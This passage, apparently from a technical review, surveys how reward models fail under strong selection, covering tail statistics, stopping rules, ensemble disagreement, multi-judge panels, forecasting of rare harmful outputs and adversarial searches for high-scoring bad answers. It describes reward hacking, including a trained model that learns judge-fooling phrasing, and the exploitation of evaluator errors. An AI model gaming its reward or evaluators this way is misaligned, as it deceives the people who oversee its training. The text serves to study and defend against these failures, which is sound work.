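A positive ξ means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means that scores have an upper bound. The method rests on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. The forum post *Forecasting extreme outcomes* explains that if the maximum of many independent draws settles into a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to the generalised extreme value family. Excesses over a high threshold have a corresponding limiting distribution with the same ξ.

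The standard error of the estimated ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores above the threshold. With 10,000 scores and a threshold at the top one per cent, k is 100 and the standard error is at least 0.1 for any heavy tail. A t-distribution with five degrees of freedom has a ξ of 0.2, so the 95% interval for the estimate would often include zero. Noise of that kind can cause an early downturn, but its tail could be mistaken for a light one in a sample this size.

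### What open reward models' scores look like

Kwa and colleagues applied probability plots and the Hill estimator to scores from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored those with Starling.

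The small model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. For Llama's texts, the exponential plot bent downward and the Hill estimate never settled. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and an outlier on the exponential plot could indicate a heavy tail. But the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere, which Kwa and colleagues considered consistent with a light tail. They give more weight to the results for Llama's texts because a chat model is a more realistic source of outputs than random tokens.

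A reward model with a limited input length has a finite number of possible inputs and therefore a highest score, so its scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The practical question is whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes the scores well over the range they cover.

Llama's texts also had no prompt in common, whereas best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt. Scores pooled from many starting points can have a different tail from the scores for any one of them. The sample was too small to rule out rare faults. If one text in 10,000 triggered an extremely high score, a sample of 16,000 would have about a 20% chance of containing none. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring sequences deliberately.

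### From light-tailed scores to harmless errors

If errors are independent of true value, light-tailed scores imply that large overstatements are rare. At least half of all outputs have a true value at or above the median, so at least half of the very large positive errors would produce very large scores, which would be visible in the plots.

If a proxy's errors are not independent of the true values, the two can cancel out in the scores. For example, a reward model might never give more than 10 points to answers whose true value is occasionally in the thousands. Its errors on those answers are huge and negative, but its scores have no long tail. Kwa and colleagues accept that a heavy-tailed value and a heavy-tailed error can add up to a light-tailed score, but they consider this unusual.

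More seriously, light-tailed errors can still do harm. Kwa and colleagues point out that the open reward models look light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues saw true value fall under strong optimization. Kwa's group favors the explanation that errors depend on true value, perhaps because outputs that exploit a reward model also tend to have features people dislike. Alternatively, they say, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones too.

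Tail statistics also depend on the scale of the scores. Squeezing every score into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function would remove any heavy tail without changing which output best-of-n picks, so tail weight alone can't reliably measure the risk in best-of-n.

### Adjusting selection to the scores

Two methods from 2026 nevertheless use unlabelled scores to decide how strongly to select. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the selection for each prompt. They divide the scores by the highest possible score, so that each score r lies between 0 and 1, and apply a version of the Hill estimator to the distances below 1. With n outputs, they use the top K = √n:

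κ = (1/K) Σ log((1 − rₖ₊₁) / (1 − rᵢ)), with k = K

A large κ means that many scores are close to the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail, though scores with a maximum can't be heavy-tailed in the usual sense. In their model, 10% of outputs score within 0.01 of the maximum when κ = 2, and only 0.01% do when κ = ½.

The method then picks an output at random, with probability proportional to

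(1 + (α − 1)r/λ)^(1/(α − 1)), where α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

Here λ and κ₀ are settings. When κ is small, α is close to 1 and the weight is close to e^(r/λ), which strongly favours the top scores. When κ is large, α is close to 2 and the weight is close to 1 + r/λ, which favours them only mildly. With λ = 0.1, an output that scores 0.9 is 55 times as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.5 under the first formula, but only 1.7 times as likely under the second.

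The reasoning is that strong selection is worth the risk when high-scoring outputs are rare, because mild selection would seldom pick them. When they are common, strong selection gains little and exposes the result to the reward model's errors. Hsu and colleagues derive this trade-off from a bound that includes those errors only as an average over the whole pool. The method therefore guards against errors among the highest-scored outputs but does not detect them.

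The experiments compared best-of-n, the mild rule and Best-of-Tails on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers per question. Accuracy under best-of-n typically rose and then fell. Accuracy under the mild rule levelled off early, while accuracy under Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than under the mild rule and did not fall afterwards. The pattern was similar on AlpacaFarm, where another reward model supplied the true values.

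These results don't establish that κ identifies the dangerous prompts. Hsu and colleagues set κ₀ to the median κ across prompts, so α exceeds 1.5 on about half the prompts however good the reward model is. They mainly compare against the two extremes, α = 1 and α = 2, so part of the benefit may come simply from using a value in between.

Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate can also be noisy with fewer than 50 outputs, where K is at most seven and the standard error is nearly 40% of κ or more. The estimate depends on the assumed maximum score too. With a maximum of 1, two scores of 0.8 and 0.9 contribute log(0.2/0.1), or 0.69, to the sum. They would contribute only 0.09 if the team had assumed a maximum of 2.

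### Stopping before wrong answers take over

Yano and colleagues use the scores to decide when to stop drawing answers. Once a problem has at least 32 answers, their method fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores. It treats the distribution with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers and the other as the scores of wrong ones. If the lower distribution has the larger spread, the method uses the crossover formula to estimate n*, the number of draws at which the highest-scored wrong answer catches up with the highest-scored correct one. It stops once the number of draws reaches n* and returns the highest-scored answer so far.

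Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers per pair. The table shows accuracy with a planned budget of 8,192 draws. "Harmed cases" are those the researchers classed as reward hacking, and "best n" is the highest accuracy at any budget from 32 to 8,192.

| Reward model | All cases, no stopping | All cases, stopping | Harmed cases, best n | Harmed cases, no stopping | Harmed cases, stopping | Draws saved |
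|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 26.1% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 16.2% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The method saved a fifth to a third of the draws with almost no loss of overall accuracy. In the harmed cases, it recovered about a quarter to just under half of the accuracy lost since the peak. It is therefore better at saving computation than at preventing harm.

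The method fails when wrong answers score higher on average than correct ones, as they did in 11.1% of Yano and colleagues' cases. In 1.4% of all cases, the wrong answers also had the smaller spread. Accuracy should then recover at large n, but the method may stop before it does. Acting only when the means differ by at least 1 point reduces that 1.4% to 0.4%, but it also reduces the share of cases in which stopping could help, from 71% to 57%.

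In most of the remaining 9.7%, wrong answers had both the higher average and the larger spread. Under the normal model, every extra draw then makes the result worse. The method classes the wrong answers as correct and never stops, so it gives no warning in the cases where selection is most damaging. It also never stops before 32 draws, which would have been too late for all six code-writing failures that Gui and colleagues found, where the best n was 1 or 2.

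The normal distributions are an approximation. On one set of mathematics problems scored by the smallest Skywork model, the normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for 45% of the sets of correct answers and 23% of the sets of wrong ones. A program that fits two distributions will return two even when the real division is between long and short answers, or when there is no division. If correct and wrong answers do form separate humps, those humps can distort the estimate in Best-of-Tails, as Hsu and colleagues warn.

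### The same scores can hide good or bad outputs

Gui and colleagues tested a simpler score-based warning, the spread of scores in the tail. They measured how well it predicted which of their 130 held-out checks would clearly benefit from a cap on n. Its AUC was 0.355, compared with 0.983 for tail excess, which uses labels. An AUC below 0.5 means that wider tails tended to occur in checks that would not clearly benefit from a cap, although the interval, 0.133 to 0.589, includes 0.5. Reversing the prediction would raise the AUC to only 0.645.

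This was one simple statistic, calculated from pools of 32 answers, so a better one might do well on the same data. But no statistic based on the scores alone can work in general, because the same scores are possible whether the top answers are mostly correct or mostly wrong.

For example, suppose two pools of 10,000 answers have identical lists of scores, and half the answers in each pool are correct. Among the 100 highest-scored answers, 90 are correct in the first pool and only 10 in the second, so tail excess is +40 points in the first and −40 in the second. Because the scores are identical, every plot, Hill estimate and fitted distribution will be identical too, and any rule based on them will select equally strongly from both pools.

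A label-free rule must therefore rest on an assumption about how scores relate to correctness. Yano and colleagues assume that correct answers score higher on average. Best-of-Tails selects more conservatively when scores crowd near the maximum, although those high-scoring answers could be correct. Yano and colleagues similarly note that when scores have a heavy tail in the usual sense, best-of-n can keep improving if most answers in the tail are correct.

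A team could test these assumptions by labeling a few answers, perhaps 30 from each of the two fitted distributions, to check that the higher one is mostly correct. This would reveal little about the very highest-scored answers. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each level, which also requires labels to identify the wrong answers. If the noise is independent of true value, the slope of the plot at high scores indicates whether the noise is heavy-tailed.

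Unlabelled scores are still useful for deciding which outputs to label. In the large docking screens, an unusually fast rise in the best score was a sign of scoring artefacts. Such a rise is a good reason to examine the top outputs, though an exceptionally good output could also cause one.

### Beyond the size of the pool

Even a fully labelled pool leaves some of the top unexamined. Suppose two reward models have the same calibration curve except in the top share d of ranks. Best-of-n can give different average results only when the winner comes from that share, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. Gui and colleagues therefore obtain the bound

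difference in V(n) ≤ (highest true value − lowest true value) × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ)

For answers that are either right or wrong, the range of true values is 1, so the second factor is the largest possible change in accuracy. The table gives it in percentage points.

| Share with an unseen defect | n = 32 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 63 | over 99.9 |
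| 0.01% | 0.3 | 10 | 63 |

A defect in the top 0.1% of scores can change best-of-32 accuracy by at most about 3 points. With 500 prompts, the standard error of measured accuracy is about 2 points, so an audit with 32 answers per prompt could easily miss the defect. This hardly matters if the team uses best-of-32, but the same defect could lower accuracy by 63 points at n = 1,000. To keep the possible loss at n = 1,000 below 3 points, the team would need to know the curve up to roughly the top one in 33,000.

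Gui and colleagues also prove that, for any pool size and any margin of error, some calibration curve matches the observed results within that margin at every n up to the pool size but brings accuracy back to the average at larger n. They advise against extending a rising curve beyond the pool. Extrapolation can succeed, as it did with Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, but results from within the pool can't guarantee that it will.

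### Forecasting rare behaviour

Extreme-value theory supports some forecasts far beyond the available sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model that behaves safely in a small test will misbehave when it receives many more requests. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Forecasting rare behaviors*, explains that with enough attempts to get around a model's safeguards, one is likely to succeed.

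For each test query, the researchers measured p, the probability that the model's output would show the harmful behaviour. They converted p to −log(−log p) and took the ten highest values. They fitted a straight line relating these values to the logarithm of the share of queries at least that risky, then extended it to rarer queries. On this line, −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the riskiest of 100 queries has a p of 0.01% and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 0.1%, the forecast is about 0.6% for 10,000 queries and 2% for 100,000.

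Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for information about dangerous substances to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one distribution to all the requests.

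These forecasts are possible because p is a graded measure of the risk itself. A query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a p of 0.1%, and the researchers could often calculate p directly from the probabilities the model gave to a particular harmful answer. They also assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. A team could use the same mathematics to forecast a reward model's highest score among 100,000 outputs, but the forecast would not show whether the output with that score is any good.

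A new kind of failure can break the trend even when the measurements are accurate. A trick that appears in one query in 50,000 would probably not appear in a test of 1,000, so it would not affect the fitted line. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and that the forecasts are sensitive to which queries it contains.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* studies outputs too rare to find by random sampling. It compares two methods, searching for inputs that produce these outputs and extrapolating from the model's internal activity. Both start from an exact definition of the output and of the distribution of inputs. Most tasks that need a reward model have no such definition of a good answer.

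## Does disagreement among reward models mark the errors?

One reward model's scores can't show which high-scored outputs are good, but a second model's scores might help. Two models trained on the same data should agree where the data make clear which of two answers is better. Where the data don't, a score depends on accidents of training, such as the random seed, the choice of examples or the starting language model. If models that differ in these ways give an output very different scores, at least one score must be wrong, and finding this out requires no label.

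### Measuring the spread

A team with several reward models can measure disagreement as follows:

1. Score every output in the pool with every model, and rank the outputs for each prompt by the model that will do the selecting.
2. Put the scores on one scale. For each model, subtract its average score for the prompt and divide by the standard deviation of its scores.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of each output's scores across the models. This is its spread.
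4. Plot the average spread against score rank, and do the same for the average score from the other models.
5. Label a few of the top outputs, including some with a wide spread and some with a narrow one.

The second step matters because scores have no fixed zero, so two models can agree completely about a set of answers while their scores for each answer differ by several points. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this during training with a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure a reward model's uncertainty, notes that developers often overlook this.

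Here are invented scores for four answers from a larger pool, after rescaling. Model A does the selecting.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 2.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Polished but wrong | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Right and clear | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Right but terse | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Model A alone would select the off-topic answer, and the wide spread in that answer's scores across the three models is a warning. Averaging the three models' scores avoids that mistake but selects the polished wrong answer, whose scores are as close together as those of the clear right answer.

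It is normal for the gap between two reward models' scores to widen somewhat near the top. If the scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, outputs that model A scores 2 standard deviations above its mean will average 1 standard deviation above the mean on model B, and outputs that A scores at 3 will average 1.5. The gap grows even though B's average score is still rising with A's, so B's average score is more informative than the gap. If B's errors are unrelated to A's ranking, B's average score at rank u rises and falls with the calibration curve Q(u), so a drop near the top is evidence that the curve falls there. But if the models share errors, B's average can keep rising while true value falls.

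### Splitting the preference data

In 2022, researchers training a chat assistant split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against the first reward model and scored the outputs with the second. The two scores rose together at first, but the second model's scores later fell behind, which suggested that the language models were exploiting errors specific to the first reward model. Larger reward models were more robust to this.

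The researchers warn that the two reward models might share weaknesses. Eisenstein and colleagues add that both started from language models trained on the same text, so the gap between their scores may understate the problem.

Another test in the same project shows how such a weakness can arise. One answer admitted not knowing something about US presidential elections, while another, written by a researcher, confidently gave wrong numbers of electors. The reward models strongly preferred the wrong answer. They were trained only on examples from language models, so neither half of the data would have contained many answers like the researcher's.

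### Early results with ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models whose scores a team compares or combines. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built ensembles from one pretrained language model. Each member had a different random final layer and trained on a different random half of the comparisons.

Gleave and Irving used an ensemble of reward models to choose which 4,096 pairs of summaries people should label, from a set of about 93,000. Reward models trained on the most disputed pairs were no more accurate than those trained on random pairs. They then trained a reward model on all the data and treated its predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving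 suspect that the members were too similar because all of them came from the same pretrained model.

Coste and colleagues had more success with a similar design, in which five reward models shared a pretrained model and training data and differed only in random seed. They compared three ways to combine the scores:

- the mean
- the lowest score from any member
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance between members

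The experiments treated a gold model's scores as the truth. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score did not fall as n rose to 12,500 when outputs were selected by the ensemble's lowest score or by its mean minus a variance penalty. It did fall when outputs were selected by the plain mean and a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than those of single reward models with clean labels, and up to 75% higher with noisy labels.

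The results were weaker in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

In the invented example, both cautious rules would rank the off-topic answer much lower. Its lowest score is −0.1, and its mean minus half the variance is about −0.2. But the polished wrong answer would still rank first under either rule, because all three models overrate it.

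### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether more varied pretraining makes an ensemble's errors more varied. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in random seed, which determined their initial weights and their sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant and writing factually accurate news summaries.

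The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. They differed more in how they scored the outputs that other models ranked highest. The table shows average scores for the best-of-n Reddit summary, using the largest reward models.

| n | Score from the selecting model | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
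|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Reward models that share a pretraining seed therefore overrate each other's highest-scored outputs, at least compared with models from different pretraining seeds. A team that checked its reward model only against copies fine-tuned from the same base would see too small a gap between its model's scores and theirs on those outputs.

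The gap between the selecting model's scores and the other models' scores widens as n grows, but this alone isn't evidence of errors that would make selection backfire. The gain measured by models with different pretraining is 76% of the selecting model's gain at n = 2, 16 and 64. Shrinkage would produce a constant share like this. With the two smaller sizes, the share fell by two or three points between n = 2 and n = 64, but the other models' scores still rose throughout.

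Two reward models picked different best-of-16 outputs on the Reddit and assistant tasks 55% to 61% of the time when their pretraining differed, and 31% to 45% of the time when it was the same. These figures may overstate the disagreement, because a pool of 16 can contain several answers of nearly equal quality. Two models choosing at random would pick different outputs 94% of the time.

As reinforcement learning on the Reddit task continued, the reward models' rankings of a prompt's outputs agreed less, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining.

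Combining five reward models helped, and it helped most when their pretraining differed. When a single large reward model selected a summary on the Reddit task at n = 64, an even larger reward model scored that summary above one from the starting model 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. The next table shows the average score the larger model gave to outputs on the assistant task after reinforcement learning against the smallest reward models.

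| Reward used in training | KL penalty 0.1 | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean of five fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Mean of five pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Varied pretraining delayed the decline and made it much smaller, but didn't remove it. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have missed some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues judged outputs with a general language model that wasn't trained on that data, they found more cases in which weaker penalties led to worse outputs.

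### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for habits that training had exaggerated. They found five, and the ensembles with varied pretraining prevented none of them:

- On the assistant task, about half the answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data.
- On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length.
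- The longest passage that a Reddit summary had in common with the original post also doubled.
- On the news task, summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries also contained far fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong.

In the preference data, people slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, but those summaries were much shorter than the ones that training produced. All the reward models seem to have extended this mild preference in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but tend to underestimate it for outputs far from the training data, where every member may give the same wrong score.

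Nobody labelled these outputs for quality, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm each habit did, and a list can be a good answer. But a team that looked only at disagreement would have had little reason to examine the lists.

### Why the record is mixed

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained two reward models with different seeds on a gold model's labels and measured how their disagreement correlated with the gold score. On outputs from the starting language model, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost unrelated to quality. The correlation was −0.70 on outputs from a language model trained to find outputs that the two reward models would score very differently.

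Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful sign of poor quality when it is large, but not when it is small. This helps explain the earlier results. Gleave and Irving measured disagreement on ordinary summaries, where small differences in score are mostly noise. Coste and colleagues, who selected from 12,500 answers, and Eisenstein and colleagues, in their training runs, were more likely to find outputs that one model badly overrated. Bukharin and colleagues doubt that penalizing disagreement throughout training is ideal, because the penalty may mostly add noise on ordinary outputs.

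The selecting model gave similar scores to both sets of outputs. When its score is high and nearly constant, a large disagreement means that the other model's score is low. The correlation of −0.70 therefore depends on the other model being right about those outputs. Two equally poor models could disagree just as much without either model's score indicating quality.

The search also looked specifically for disagreement, so it would miss any bad output that both models overrated. The experiment shows that outputs with very large disagreement tend to be bad, but not what share of bad outputs have large disagreement. A team would need to know that share before treating agreement as a sign that an output is good.

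### Why agreement can't rule out a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a simple model of this problem. Suppose that J reward models score an output, and that each score is the true value R plus a shared error c and a private error u:

score from model j = R + c + uⱼ

If these errors are independent and average zero, then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

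average squared spread = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

The shared error appears only in the first formula because it moves every score by the same amount and so doesn't affect the differences between them. Suppose four models each have a total error variance of 1. If all of that error is private, the average squared spread is 0.75 and the mean score's error variance is 0.25. If 90% of it is shared, the squared spread drops to a tenth of its previous value, 0.075, while the mean score's error variance nearly quadruples to 0.925.

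Afrin and Shihab prove that the models' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Suppose every model gives lists two extra points. Lists might really be two points better, or the models might all have the same bias. The scores would be identical in both cases, however many models the team added. As with a single model's scores, the team would need outside evidence or an assumption about the errors to tell the cases apart.

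They also tested four reward models from three families on best-of-32. Compared with using a single model, averaging the four reduced the overstatement of the winner's quality by a third to nearly a half, but reduced the winner's shortfall from the best available answer by only 10% to 16%. They estimated that the four models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This figure is rough because they used another reward model's scores as the truth. Noise in those scores looks like an error that all four models share, which makes the estimate too low, while errors that the reference model shares with them make it too high.

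### Judges from unrelated developers

A team could try to avoid shared errors by using language models from different companies as judges. Several studies have estimated how many independent judges such a panel is worth. As with several labels on one prompt, J judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to about J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges.

A panel of judges is usually equivalent to only a few independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling product data, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so using different families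 helped only partly.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared panels on the same 400 answer pairs from a reward-model benchmark. "Frontier" here means the most capable commercial models, and majority accuracy counts ties as wrong.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
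| Ten open-weight judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier judges | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If one of them selected the outputs, the other two would often endorse its errors. Errors by frontier and open-weight judges had an average correlation of only 0.07, so a mix of the two kinds was equivalent to twice as many independent judges as the six frontier models alone.

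That number can be high even when the judges are poor. A judge that tossed a coin would raise it without adding any information, because its errors would be unrelated to anyone else's. The open-weight judges were right only 63% of the time, so some of their independence probably came from random error. Three frontier judges had the highest majority accuracy, even though they were equivalent to the fewest independent judges. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% compared with 68.0% for GPT, Claude and Grok.

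These studies measure errors over whole datasets. Selecting for high scores can make the problem worse, because it favors outputs that every judge overrates. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics. The reward was the average probability that the answer was correct, as estimated by four judge models from different families. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The language model had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the judges scored highly even when the answer was wrong.

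Showing the judge a few correct answers helped more than adding extra judges. In runs where the language model judged its own work, Rentschler and Roberts showed it the correct answer for 1% of the problems it judged. This largely prevented the collapse, and accuracy slipped only slightly. When they showed it the answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. Without correct answers, the model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

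### Cheaper ways to estimate uncertainty

Running several complete reward models is expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *RewardUQ* compares four:

- several small scoring networks on top of one shared language model
- several sets of small adjustments to one language model's weights
- repeated scoring with parts of the network randomly switched off
- a statistical estimate of the uncertainty in a single final layer

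None of the four methods was consistently best. The language model's size and training mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that leave the language model unchanged worked better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. The comparison used benchmark pairs, so it doesn't show which method would best identify bad outputs after strong selection. All four methods also start from a single pretrained model, the design that Gleave and Irving blamed for their weak results.

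Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, train a reward model that contains several specialized parts, then merge the parts into a single ordinary model that takes no extra compute to run. In reinforcement learning, the better versions generally reached higher gold scores than ensembles of four random seeds, but the gold score still declined after its peak. The merged model also returns only one score, so a team has no disagreement to inspect.

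*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains one reward model to give a margin of error with each score, then adjusts the margins on held-out data, a method known as conformal prediction. The standard guarantee applies on average over outputs like the held-out ones, so margins that are right for 95% of outputs could still be wrong for every output in the top one per cent. The paper leaves broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work.

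### Labelling both kinds of output

Disagreement is most useful for deciding which outputs to label. Suppose a team takes the highest-scored output for each of 1,000 prompts. Its reward models disagree strongly about 250 and broadly agree about the other 750. The team labels 30 random outputs from each group and finds 21 errors among the disputed outputs and 9 among the others. The estimated error rates are 70% and 30%, so disagreement did indicate where errors were more common.

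The estimate for all 1,000 outputs weights each group by its size:

0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%

If the team had labelled only the disputed outputs, it might have reported an error rate of 70%. If it had also assumed that the undisputed outputs had no errors, it would have reported 17.5%. Labelling 60 outputs chosen at random from all 1,000 would have estimated the overall rate about as precisely, with a standard error of 6.3 points instead of 6.6. But the team would have found about 24 errors instead of 30, and repairing a reward model requires examples of its errors.

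Some of the labels should still go to the undisputed outputs. In this example, they contain about 225 errors, compared with 175 among the disputed ones. Adding reward models with the same weaknesses would not expose the errors in the undisputed outputs.

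## What does a search for bad high-scoring outputs show?

A random sample can easily miss a rare fault that a long training run might still find. A search is an attempt to produce bad high-scoring outputs by using the scores to decide what to try next.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how much effort such a search can save. They tested simulated humanoids that had learned to stand without falling. A typical one fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so random testing would have needed about 330,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the 300,000 used in training. The researchers then trained a network to predict falls from the starting pose, using records from earlier in training, when falls were more common. Trying the poses with the highest predicted risk typically produced a fall within about 33 attempts. The method depends on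 failures late in training resembling earlier ones.

A search of this kind can provide evidence for three separate claims about a proxy:

- Bad outputs with high scores exist. One confirmed example proves this.
- A language model trained on the proxy would learn to write them. This depends on how likely the outputs are to begin with and how far training moves the model.
- They are common among the outputs that selection returns. Only a sample of those outputs can show this.

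Most searches prove only the claim about existence.

### Training a language model to find the errors

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed training agents to discover a reward model's weaknesses. Users would review the discoveries and add them to the training data, though the researchers warned that this might take more data than a team could afford. Bukharin and colleagues built a system of this kind, called Adv-RM, in which a second reward model does most of the reviewing. It works as follows:

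1. For each prompt, calculate the average score that the target reward model gives to ordinary outputs. This is the threshold T.
2. Train a language model to write outputs that score above T on the target model but very low on the second model.
3. Keep the outputs that score above T and have an unusually large gap between the two scores.
4. Check them with a gold model, language-model judges or people.

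With S₁ for the target model's score and S₂ for the second model's, the reward in step 2 is

S₁ − λS₂ if S₁ > T, and S₁ minus a large constant otherwise

The researchers set λ to between 8 and 12. At λ = 10, an output with scores of 1 and −2 gets 21, while one with scores of 3 and 2 gets −17. The search therefore ranks an output that the second model scores very low above one that both models score high. With equal weights on the two scores, success fell from 93% to 16%. Without the threshold, it fell to zero, presumably because the search returned outputs that both models scored low.

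Bukharin and colleagues used two definitions of success. Under the standard definition, an output succeeds if the target model scores it above another answer to the same prompt but the gold model scores it below that answer. This can happen by chance when the two answers are similar. The strict definition requires the output to score above average on the target model and at least 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold model.

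The table shows success rates on 128 prompts in the synthetic setting, where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true values and the target had 8 billion parameters.

| Search | Standard, training prompts | Strict, training prompts | Standard, test prompts | Strict, test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 99.3% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain overoptimization | 8.3% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
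| Synonym swaps | 9.6% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Changes of style | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The row for plain overoptimization comes closest to showing which outputs ordinary training would produce. The researchers trained a language model on the target's score alone, for three times as many steps as gave the best results. Many of its outputs were still good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The training run produced very bad outputs with above-average scores for only 1% to 3% of prompts, although such outputs existed for almost every prompt.

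Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three reward models that were then among the best on *RewardBench*. For these models, they used only the standard definition. Four people judged about 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B | Overoptimization, judged by people |
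|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The paper summarizes these results as success rates of over 80%, which slightly overstates the result for Nemotron 340B. The 24% from Llama 405B shows how much a success rate can depend on the judge. Outputs that fool the reward model may also fool a language-model judge. The researchers counted a model judge's verdict only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers, so inconsistent verdicts lowered the rate.

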